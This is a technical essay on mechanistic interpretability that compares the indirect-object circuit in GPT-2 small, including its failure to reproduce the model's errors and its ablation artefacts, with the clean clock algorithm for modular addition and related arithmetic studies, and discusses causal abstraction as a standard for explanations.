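| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 11.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

The 26 heads give the right answer on most sentences where GPT-2 small goes wrong, so they describe a somewhat better model than the real one. They come close to a rule that always picks the correct name, which would agree with the model on all of its correct answers and none of its errors. The usual score doesn't reflect this difference, since the 26 heads score 0.956 on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

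The result depends partly on the ablation method. When ablation replaces outputs with those from other sentences instead of with means, the 26 heads reproduce 40.6% of the errors, but their agreement on correct answers falls to 91.2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the circuit making more mistakes in general.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin, because the errors tend to be near ties. If "Courtney" outscores "Sara" by only 0.1, almost any disturbance could reverse the order, so a circuit could miss the error without missing anything important. The 26 heads agreed with the model on 94.9% of the close correct answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors. Random disturbances should reverse near ties in both directions, but this circuit nearly always reverses them in favour of the correct name.

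In other cases, small margins explain more of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors. For EAP-IG, matching reduces this gap from 57 percentage points to 40. In one circuit for multiple-choice science questions in a Llama model, matching reduces agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the circuit's 54.9% agreement on errors. Poor agreement on errors therefore does not always mean that a circuit is missing a mechanism, but for the 26 heads it is hard to explain any other way.

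The search methods might also miss errors because their data contain so few. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. But the gap can remain even when errors are common. On science questions that a Gemma model gets wrong 38% of the time, a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors. One exception is an EAP-IG circuit for completing the documentation of computer functions, which reproduced a larger share of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

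### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next tried to repair the 26-head circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, for a small set that would reproduce the model's errors without losing many of its correct answers. They chose 63 additions, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model gets wrong.

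| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| The 26 heads with a constant bonus for the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| The 26 heads and 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The additions recover 137 more errors and lose 106 correct answers. The constant bonus in the middle row would recover most of the errors if the original circuit simply favoured the correct name a little too much on every sentence. It doesn't recover most of them, so the missing heads must supply information that differs from sentence to sentence.

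Random additions of the same size and structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from including more of the model, but most of it depends on which heads one adds. The expanded circuit has 89 head-and-position pairs instead of 26. On another 5,200 sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues had allowed in their search.

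The larger circuit made it possible to trace how particular errors arise. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model prefers "Courtney". Some of the added heads bring in information about the object, the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". This alters the signal that normally steers the name movers away from that name, so they attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name.

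Zhang and colleagues tested this route on all 137 newly recovered errors. They took the altered S-inhibition signal from the larger circuit and fed it to the name movers of the original one. The name movers then made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the sentences. The original heads can therefore produce most of these errors if they receive the altered signal.

To test the role of the object, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from it with information from an otherwise identical sentence about a snack. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier output, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence in these cases therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, and some reaches the output another way. It remains unknown why a bone weakens the suppression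 of "Courtney".

A smaller group of errors involves the correct name itself. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents that name, which makes the name movers less likely to attend to it and the negative heads more likely to do so. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The recipe of discarding the repeated name leaves out the object. On most sentences this causes no error, because the object's influence is too weak to change the answer. The errors occur on the few sentences where it is strong enough, so a circuit chosen for its average performance could omit that influence.

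### Why accuracy is 80% in one study and 99.3% in another

The object also matters in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). The paper reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of 300 sentences right, which is surprisingly low given that Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for the same model.

The results differ mainly because the papers define a correct answer differently. Wang and colleagues require only that the correct name outscore the repeated one, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write the next few tokens and require the first word to be the correct name. Suppose the correct name is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John". If the most likely next words are "the", "Mary" and "John", in that order, the answer is right by the first standard and wrong by the second. On the same sentences, the stricter standard can only lower the score. Zhang and colleagues,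 who compared the two names, found 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, an accuracy of 99.1%.

The sentences also differ. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects, and one of them, "the keys", accounts for most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences containing "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random samples of sentences, the failure rate with "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%.

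Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that a feature of the model's activity related to cryptographic keys was interfering with the choice of name. Removing it lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, so it was not the cause, or at least not by itself. Their scoring also doesn't show whether anything interfered with the choice of name. People often mention the keys to the car or the house, so the model may have continued with "the" while still preferring the correct name to the repeated one. Comparing the two names' logits on those 45 sentences would settle this.

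Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 80% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 80% and the 99.3% measure different abilities. The 99.3% is the relevant figure for a circuit meant to explain how the model chooses between two names, while the 80% is relevant to predicting what the model will write.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

If both names occur twice, the recipe discards both and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues exploited this weakness by inserting a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

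| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Repeated giver preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (John) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient (Mary) | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the model does worse because the recipient's name is repeated, not because a sentence is added. Wang and colleagues thus used their knowledge of the circuit to predict correctly that the model would do worse on such inputs, though they concede that somebody could have found these sentences without it. The result also suggests that the recipe is incomplete, because the model still ranks the right name higher more than three times out of four when the recipe gives no answer.

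Wang and colleagues had not run the circuit itself on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 200 sentences of each kind, including some that mention the recipient three times.

| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
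|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model's confidence in the answer falls as the recipient's name is repeated, while the circuit's barely changes. The circuit performs best relative to the model on the sentences where its algorithm should fail completely.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The heads that detect repetition belong to the circuit only at the second mention of the giver, and the test replaces their output with an average at every other position. In the full model, the second "Mary" also triggers a signal that a name has recurred, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, only the signal from "John" remains, so head 8.6 concentrates on "John" and the name movers avoid that name. The choice of which position to preserve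 therefore in effect supplies the name to suppress.

They call this S2 hacking, after the label for the giver's second mention. It does not inflate the 87% on ordinary sentences, where only one name repeats and there is no competing signal to remove. But it means the circuit, as Wang and colleagues specified it, does not explain how the model decides between two repeated names.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they found all the original heads again, along with extra connections from the additional words. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original when the recipient appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times. The model seems to process these sentences using the same heads with more inputs, not a different mechanism.

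### Circuits found on one sentence form and tried on another

Results are less favourable when the sentences change more. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four tasks. The versions of a task keep the same relation between question and answer but differ in complexity (such as two people or three), grammar (active or passive sentences) or subject matter (names or single letters). They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then tested whether each circuit worked on another version about as well as that version's own circuit.

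| Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence task in GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence task in three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks in three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, no two versions of the sentence task had circuits that transferred equally well in both directions. One-way transfer may simply mean that one version needs everything the other needs and something more. In Llama, for instance, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three. One pair in GPT-2 small showed no transfer in either direction, which is stronger evidence that the model handles those two versions differently, though it is only one pair.

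These findings are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues, who only added mentions of a name to the sentence. Rai and colleagues changed more and tested how well a circuit performs, whereas the 92% and 85% figures measure how many connections two circuits share. Two circuits can share many connections and still fail on each other's sentences if the ones they don't share are essential. Across all the tasks, pairs of circuits that failed in both directions still had a median overlap of 45% (connections in both circuits as a share of those in either), not much lower than the 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. Rai and colleagues also tested only automatically found circuits, so their results don't show how the 26 heads would do on passive sentences or with three people.

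A high faithfulness score cannot establish that a model uses one mechanism for a task. Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, and ran a single circuit search on the mixture in Llama. The circuit for each task fails on the other. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on the sums, the same as the circuit found on sums alone, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on box questions alone. It contained parts of both mechanisms, but this could not be seen from the scores.

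Wang and colleagues' sentences are far more alike than sums and boxes, but they also come in two kinds, with the repeated name either first or second. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the 26 heads consistently recover more of the logit difference when the repeated name comes first. The model may treat the two orders somewhat differently, or it may use the same mechanism for both and only rely more on outside heads in one, and we can't tell which from the 87% average.

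## Why one circuit is clean and the other is not

The clock formula describes a network trained only on modular addition, while the 26 heads belong to a model trained to predict general text. The two cases differ in task, training and unit of description (waves in one, attention heads in the other). Any of these differences could explain why a short formula fits the first circuit and not the second. Later experiments change one of these factors and keep the others roughly the same.

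### The sentence task in a network that learned nothing else

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trains very small transformers on a version of the sentence task reduced to names. Each input has three names, such as "John Mary Mary" or "John Mary John", followed by a marker that signals the network to output the name that occurs once. With six names, there are only 60 possible inputs. A one-layer network with two heads and no MLP answered all of them correctly. It has a few hundred weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

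One attention head was not enough to identify the indirect object, and gave each of the two names in the input a probability of about 50%. A head applies the same transformation to every name it reads, so if it copies names, reading the repeated name again can only raise that name's score. The best such a head can do is ignore the third name, which is the repeat, and leave the two names tied. A head that subtracts names would give the repeated name the lowest score, but the four names that are not in the input would then score higher than both names that are.

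Two heads can divide the work. For "John Mary Mary", it goes roughly as follows.

1. The first head reads the first two names and adds both to the residual stream, which gives John + Mary.
2. The second head adds John − Mary.
3. The total is 2 × John, so John gets the highest logit.

The division is not perfect, since part of the second head's output also lies along John + Mary.

The second head seems to get its contrast mainly from the third name. When Adhikari gave all the names the same average embedding, this head attended mostly to the third position, which always holds the repeated name. If that name is Mary, reading and subtracting it is enough to solve the task, because John + Mary − Mary = John.

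Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to whichever earlier name is not repeated. In a one-layer network, the repetition itself cannot cause this, because the final marker scores each name only by its identity and position. The ratio of attention between the first two names is therefore the same whichever of them comes third. The preference can only come from scores that differ from name to name, so even this tiny network seems to treat its six names differently, which the add-and-subtract description leaves out.

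In a network with two layers of one head each, the first layer's output mainly changes where the second layer attends, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change where the name mover heads attend.

Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. The experiment supports this only in part, because it also removes most features of English from the task. The names always occupy the same three positions, and without information about position, accuracy fell to about 70%. There are no places or objects, and the network never has to work out which words are names or whether a name should come next. All 60 inputs were also in the training data, so perfect accuracy does not show that the network could handle a new one. The experiment shows that two heads are enough to discard a repeated name. GPT-2 small must have its other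 heads for some other reason, which could be the demands of English, general training or both.

### Addition in language models

Language models also do arithmetic, so we can study models with general training on a task with exact answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100 with a version of the clock algorithm. The models represent each number on several circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line that tracks its size. In GPT-J, one of the three, a few attention heads bring both numbers to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the same kind of pattern for the sum, and later MLPs convert it to logits. At some layers, a fitted pattern with nine terms restored the right answer better than 27 principal components. But Kantamneni and Tegmark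 could not isolate the step that combines the two sets of angles, and they accept that the clock may be one method among several. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J and similar models and found many partial rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers are enough for each operation, and most respond to a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. On the problems a rule covers, removing all its neurons lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy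 did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the answer. On problems the model gets wrong, the relevant neurons together raised the right answer's logit slightly less than on problems it gets right, although there was no shortage of them.

These accounts partly describe the same thing in different words. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum is even follows both a rule about remainders and a wave of period 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) came closest to reconciling the accounts. It traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle of 12, but it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the neurons it uses for ordinary sums and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on that circle.

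Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they removed all the other neurons in that layer, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A single neuron looks like a partial rule. Of the two with period 2, one is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other only when both numbers are even. But together, the neurons in a group write a point on a circle whose angle gives the sum modulo that group's period. Each neuron in this model multiplies two separate readings of the stream, so it can supply the kind of product the clock algorithm needs. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input from each reading.

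The rest of the process is less clean. Moving these points changed the model's answer only when Feucht and colleagues made the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the answer. On months questions that the model got wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of their tests. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum to a month, a step they did not analyse.

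Three other results from 2026 leave the dispute open. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama models use many of the same neurons for sums written as symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, copying those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But they sorted the neurons into the categories of Nikankin and colleagues, so their results do not test whether groups of neurons form waves.

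Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) raise a problem for the clock account in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They found shapes much like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark in the same three models, but a shape that seems to encode one quantity may belong to another. In 23 × 17, for instance, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a pattern that tracks the digit may really encode the 21. After they removed such related quantities, only 19% of 1,330 shapes counted as belonging to the quantity under study. The other shapes affected the output about as often as these did, so a model may still use a shape that belongs to a related quantity. Finding waves in a model is also weak evidence that it adds with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models in general represent numbers with waves, but that only some combinations of data, design and training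 method arrange the numbers so that a linear readout can separate them.

The 28 neurons are still the best evidence that general training can produce something like the addition network's algorithm. But the model containing them also makes mistakes and has other ways to compute the answer, so an exact task does not guarantee a clean circuit.

### Multiplication in two sets of waves

A circuit can also look messy because researchers describe it in unsuitable terms. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). The embeddings used waves at every frequency, whereas a few are enough for addition. Nguyen found the same dense mixture in a network that multiplied modulo 113 and used Nanda and colleagues' design and training settings. After Nguyen reordered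 the numbers, only four frequencies stood out.

Multiplication modulo 7 shows how the reordering works. The powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. The numbers 5 and 6 have exponents 5 and 3, so their product has exponent 8. Because the powers repeat every six steps, exponent 8 gives the same number as exponent 2, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

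On a dial with six marks, 5 is therefore at 300 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their angles add to 480 degrees, which is the same position as 120, where 2 is. A network that places numbers on the circle in order of their exponents can multiply with the clock algorithm. Only the lookup at the start and the readout at the end have to change.

Nguyen left out 0, and the other 112 numbers modulo 113 are all powers of 3. The table compares two descriptions of one trained network, one using waves in the numbers and the other using waves in their exponents as powers of 3.

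| | Waves in the number | Waves in the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Concentration (0 if all frequencies are equal, 1 at most) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Number theory predicts the dense mixture. If we set the cosine and sine of any one frequency in the exponent to zero at input 0, their combined energy is spread exactly evenly over all 56 ordinary frequencies. The earlier measurement was correct, but it could not reveal a simple pattern in the exponents.

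The four main frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. At the three even ones, a number and its negative (such as 5 and 108) are at the same point, so only frequency 47 can separate them.

Furuta and colleagues had already found a hint that addition and multiplication share a computation. They took the embedding from a network trained on addition and froze it in a new network, which then learned multiplication less well. But when they instead transferred and froze everything between the embedding and the unembedding, the new network learned multiplication faster from a small training set. One would expect this if the two operations need different lookups but the same steps in between.

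Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in the embedding and the neurons, not from ablations, so it does not settle how the network combines the angles. The pattern also appeared with only about 80% of random starting weights. Still, the same network that had seemed to have no simple description turned out to have one.

### Whether attention heads are the wrong unit

The sentence circuit might also look simpler if it were described in units other than attention heads. Heads are convenient to ablate, but one head can have several functions. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten sparse-autoencoder features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. "Name mover" therefore describes what a head does in these sentences, which may be a small part of what it does overall.

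Even within the sentence task, one head can do several things. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits each head's matrices into separate directions. In name mover 9.9, different directions recognise names, favour names that have not yet occurred and suppress those that have. The last two functions closely resemble steps 2 and 3 of the procedure that Wang and colleagues assign to several classes of heads.

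Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divided weight matrices into components that each read one direction in the residual stream and write another. Their method used no information about the known circuit in training, yet it recovered components for duplicate detection, induction, S-inhibition and name moving. For example, one component in head 3.0 and another in head 5.5 feed the S-inhibition component in head 8.6. These results support the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned and narrow each role to a small part of a head.

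The signals can also be described more simply. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* built features directly from three facts about each sentence: the correct name, the repeated name and which comes first. As few as three active features approximate the activity at each point in the circuit well, and swapping one of them changes a single fact precisely. But the researchers chose these three facts in advance, so the result shows that the model's activity can be described this way, not whether anything else in the sentence matters.

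So far, features have refined the old circuit without replacing it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* traced features instead of heads and found a circuit that agreed closely with that of Wang and colleagues. Features also haven't made the model's errors easier to explain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to predict from the activity in layer 8 whether GPT-2 small would fail on a sentence. The 100 most relevant features predicted failure no better than the raw activity (0.927 against 0.929 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). The feature most strongly associated with failure also changed when they drew new sentences, and the original one ranked first in only one of five samples.

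For multiplication, we know which waves to use, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Nobody knows a comparable rule for English sentences, so failing to find a better unit doesn't show that none exists. But a better unit could remove only some of the mess, because the object in the sentence affects which name GPT-2 small rates as more likely, and an accurate description in any unit would have to include that effect.

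### Weight decay and the other explanations

Weight decay might also explain why the addition network is so tidy, since it drives the cleanup phase that removes most of the memorised answers. The networks of Yip and colleagues fit this explanation, because they had much weaker weight decay and kept more of the doubled frequencies. But strong weight decay is not enough. Furuta and colleagues used the same coefficient as Nanda and colleagues to train networks on many other formulas, including polynomials that do not factor into simpler expressions. On the hardest of these, the networks did not generalise and no clear pattern of waves emerged.

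Adhikari's experiment provides little evidence about whether weight decay is necessary. The coefficient was 0.01, compared with 1 in the addition network, but the training method multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, which peaked at 0.1 instead of 0.001. At that peak, each step shrank the weights by 0.1%, as in the addition network, although the updates competing with this shrinkage were also larger. The network is also so small that it has little room for leftovers.

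Weight decay probably also has less to remove in a language model. In the addition network, it can eventually shrink the memorised answers with almost no increase in the loss. A head in GPT-2 small that contributes little to the sentence task may be useful for other text, in which case training would tend to preserve it. If most heads have several roles, as Kissane and colleagues estimate, this is likely to be common. It would explain why some heads have small or overlapping effects on this task without assuming a fault in training, but it doesn't by itself explain why backup heads compensate for missing name movers.

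General training therefore seems the most likely reason why the sentence task uses so many heads. The unit of description can make a circuit look more complicated than it is, as it did for multiplication, but changing the unit has not yet produced a formula for the sentence task. The task itself matters too. Addition and multiplication have an algebraic structure that a network can use for every input. In English, the influence of an object such as a bone may reflect a real regularity in text that doesn't help with these sentences.

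The available experiments cannot fully separate the effects of the task from those of the training. The clean circuits in this comparison all come from networks trained on one small, exactly defined task, including Adhikari's symbolic sentences. None of them comes from a network of GPT-2 small's size and design trained only on the English templates of Wang and colleagues. If such a network used a handful of heads and ignored the objects, general training would be the main cause of the complexity in GPT-2 small. If it still needed dozens of heads, the cause would more likely be the size of the network or the variety of the sentences.

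## What separates an exact algorithm from an approximate one

Researchers tested the clock formula and the 26 heads in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. The table compares the two on five practical questions.

| Question | Addition modulo 113 | Sentence task in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Can one check every input? | Yes, all 12,769 | Only if one limits the task to fixed templates |
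| What happens without everything outside the circuit? | The loss falls | The logit difference falls by 13% in the original test |
| Does the explanation predict the errors? | The network makes none | About one in seven |
| Do other ablation methods give the same verdict? | Yes, in the few comparisons made | No, scores range from below 0% to above 100% |
| Does the explanation hold when one removes parts? | Yes, only the key frequencies matter | Partly, because other heads compensate |

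Whether one can check every input depends on the task, not on how good the explanation is. The addition network trained on 80% of all pairs has the same 12,769 possible inputs, but the clock formula describes its logits much less accurately. Running GPT-2 small on every sentence the templates allow would not make the 26 heads match it any better.

The addition network's loss is low enough to show that it makes no errors. A wrong answer leaves at most half of the probability for the right one, so the loss on that question is at least 0.69. A single mistake would therefore give an average loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ over all 12,769 questions, more than 200 times what Nanda and colleagues measured on unseen pairs. Without errors, nobody can test whether the clock formula predicts them. The formula would not predict any that did occur, because every wave in it peaks at the correct sum.

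The same network still made errors just before cleanup, when the clock algorithm was already largely in place. The formula would have given the right sum where the network gave a wrong one, much as the 26 heads give the right name where GPT-2 small gives the wrong one. Cleanup ended these errors mainly by removing memorised answers. An algorithm can therefore come to describe a network much better without changing much, because the fit also depends on what else the network is doing.

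The last two rows partly reflect the depth of the networks. When Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the logits, there was no later part of the network to be affected by the change, whereas in GPT-2 small there usually is. A fairer comparison would replace the output of the addition network's attention heads in several different ways. Setting that output to zero made the network perform far worse than guessing, so another replacement might well give a different result.

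The second row is the most informative of the five, because it concerns what the explanation leaves out.

### Idealization: noise or a working cause

Scientists often leave out details, such as friction, on purpose. A block on a frictionless slope of angle θ accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. With a friction coefficient μ, it accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ). If μ is 0.05, the frictionless formula gives a value about 9% too high at 30 degrees and more than twice the true value at 5 degrees. Below about 3 degrees, a block at rest does not move.

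In the indirect-object task, the object being given can decide the answer only when the two names are nearly tied. One might therefore defend the 26 heads as an idealization that works when one name is clearly favored.

The comparison with friction is imperfect. Physicists know the law of friction, so they can calculate where the frictionless formula becomes inaccurate and add friction back in, but nobody has a law for how much each object weakens the suppression of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues knowingly set aside the MLPs and the question of why the model outputs a name at all, and those omissions are idealizations. They did not know about the object's influence, so its omission was a gap. Now that Zhang and colleagues have found that influence, someone could deliberately leave it out to shorten the account.

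In the addition network, most of what the formula leaves out looks like noise because removing it improves the answers, though a part that does harm on average can still have structure. The heads that carry the object's influence in GPT-2 small also do harm, but researchers can trace how they do it. The addition network's leftovers include a small wave in a − b and probably some remains of memorised answers, which would help explain how the network handles its training pairs.

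Whether to call something "noise" is therefore provisional and depends on what the explanation is for. The label suits the addition network better because nobody has found anything in the leftovers that changes an answer. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the ideal gas law as a successful case of this sort. The law is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and manipulating them.

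### Real patterns and the cost of a description

In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full record. For example, a full record of a picture made of 900 dots in black and white stripes needs 900 bits, one for each dot. If nine dots have the wrong colour, one can instead describe the stripes in a few words and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, which adds roughly 90 bits. With 90 wrong dots, the list would be as long as the full record, although a more efficient code would still save some bits.

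Someone who can tolerate a few errors can drop the list of exceptions to the pattern. Dennett accepted that two people might then choose different patterns in the same data, each with its own error rate, and that neither would be wrong.

The clock formula does very well by this standard. It describes about 1.44 million logits with ten numbers (five frequencies and five coefficients) and accounts for 95% of their variance. "Add modulo 113" is even shorter and predicts the answers without error, so the longer formula is useful only for predicting the logits or the effect of a change inside the network.

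Always picking the name that isn't repeated predicts GPT-2 small's choice more accurately than the sentence circuit does. On the 26,000 new sentences that Zhang and colleagues used, the model chose the repeated name 225 times, so this rule is wrong 225 times. Their percentages imply that the circuit's 26 heads disagree with the model about 370 times, and the larger circuit with 63 additions about 340 times. Either circuit also takes far more computation than the rule, because it requires running the heads along with all the MLPs.

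The circuit does provide some information that the rule lacks. When the 26 heads produce the repeated name, the full model also produces it in about 15% of cases, compared with 0.9% of all sentences. The account of the position and token signals also predicts what happens when someone swaps the output of the S-inhibition heads, which the rule does not. The circuit therefore captures a real pattern in how the model responds to internal changes, but it is too complex for the accuracy it provides as a summary of the model's outputs.

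Gao and Gao (2026) found a more compact pattern in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters a list of sentences labelled with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and had the models label a new sentence. In one model, about 90 heads attend to the labels of earlier sentences from the same class and copy them. The attention each head gives these labels follows a formula based on the number of matching labels, the total number of labels, and the head's tendency to attend to the start of the prompt instead. The formula has three constants per head, but two appear only as a sum, so the data determine just two values per head.

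The formula also predicted attention on prompts with one example per class, using constants fitted on prompts with twelve examples, but it failed on longer prompts. Gao and Gao found that each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so further examples only divide the same total. A circuit in a generally trained model can thus follow a short formula, but only within a certain range, and one cannot tell where that range ends from a good fit inside it.

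### Matching interventions within a stated error

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm. One needs a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every allowed change i,

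τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change first and then running the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equality does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own group of network parts.

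For example, suppose we run the addition network on 100 + 50 and on 3 + 5, then replace the first sum's point at frequency 14 with the second's, leaving the other four frequencies unchanged. In the clock algorithm with equal weights, this swap lowers the score of the answer 37 from 5 to 3.17 and determines a new score for each of the other 112 candidates. If the network implements the algorithm, the same swap along its two readout directions for frequency 14 should change the logits in the same way, after allowing for the network's own weights. Removing one frequency at a time, as Nanda and colleagues did, is a simpler version of this test.

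No trained network is likely to satisfy the equation exactly at the level of logits. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow an error. They choose a distance d between states of the algorithm and call the algorithm an approximate abstraction with error α if

max d(τ(network after i), algorithm after ω(i)) ≤ α,

where the maximum covers all inputs and all allowed changes. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

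Wang and colleagues measured the average logit difference after each of six swaps in the S-inhibition heads. The formula 2.31p + 0.99t, which predicts the logit difference from the position and token signals, is within 0.45 of all six averages. It is therefore an approximate abstraction with α = 0.45 for those swaps, when results are averaged. An error of 0.45 changes the odds between the two names by a factor of about 1.6. For single sentences α must be at least as large, but the averages are not enough to determine how much larger.

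α also depends on the choice of distance, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the researcher. The researcher can give zero weight to variables that do not matter for the purpose at hand. If the distance is zero whenever the network and the algorithm choose the same answer, then the addition network matches the clock algorithm with α = 0 as long as nobody changes anything inside the network, even though their logits differ.

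Millière and Buckner describe a different measure, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm behave alike. It can rank explanations differently from α. Suppose one explanation is always off by 0.1 and therefore picks the wrong winner in the 2% of cases that are nearly tied. Another is perfect in 99% of cases and off by 10 in the rest. The second has the higher share of matches, but its largest error is 100 times the first one's. Beckers and colleagues also define measures based on the average error over inputs or the probability that the error exceeds a threshold. The threshold measure suits someone worried about rare but serious failures.

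One change in the algorithm can correspond to many changes in the network. Beckers and colleagues compare this to setting a room to 70 °F, which nobody takes to mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though the average could be 70 °F. They propose weighting the possible low-level changes by how likely each one is. The same problem arises with different kinds of ablation. If all of them count, α has to cover the one with the largest error, so a researcher who reports a smaller error has to specify which replacements it covers.

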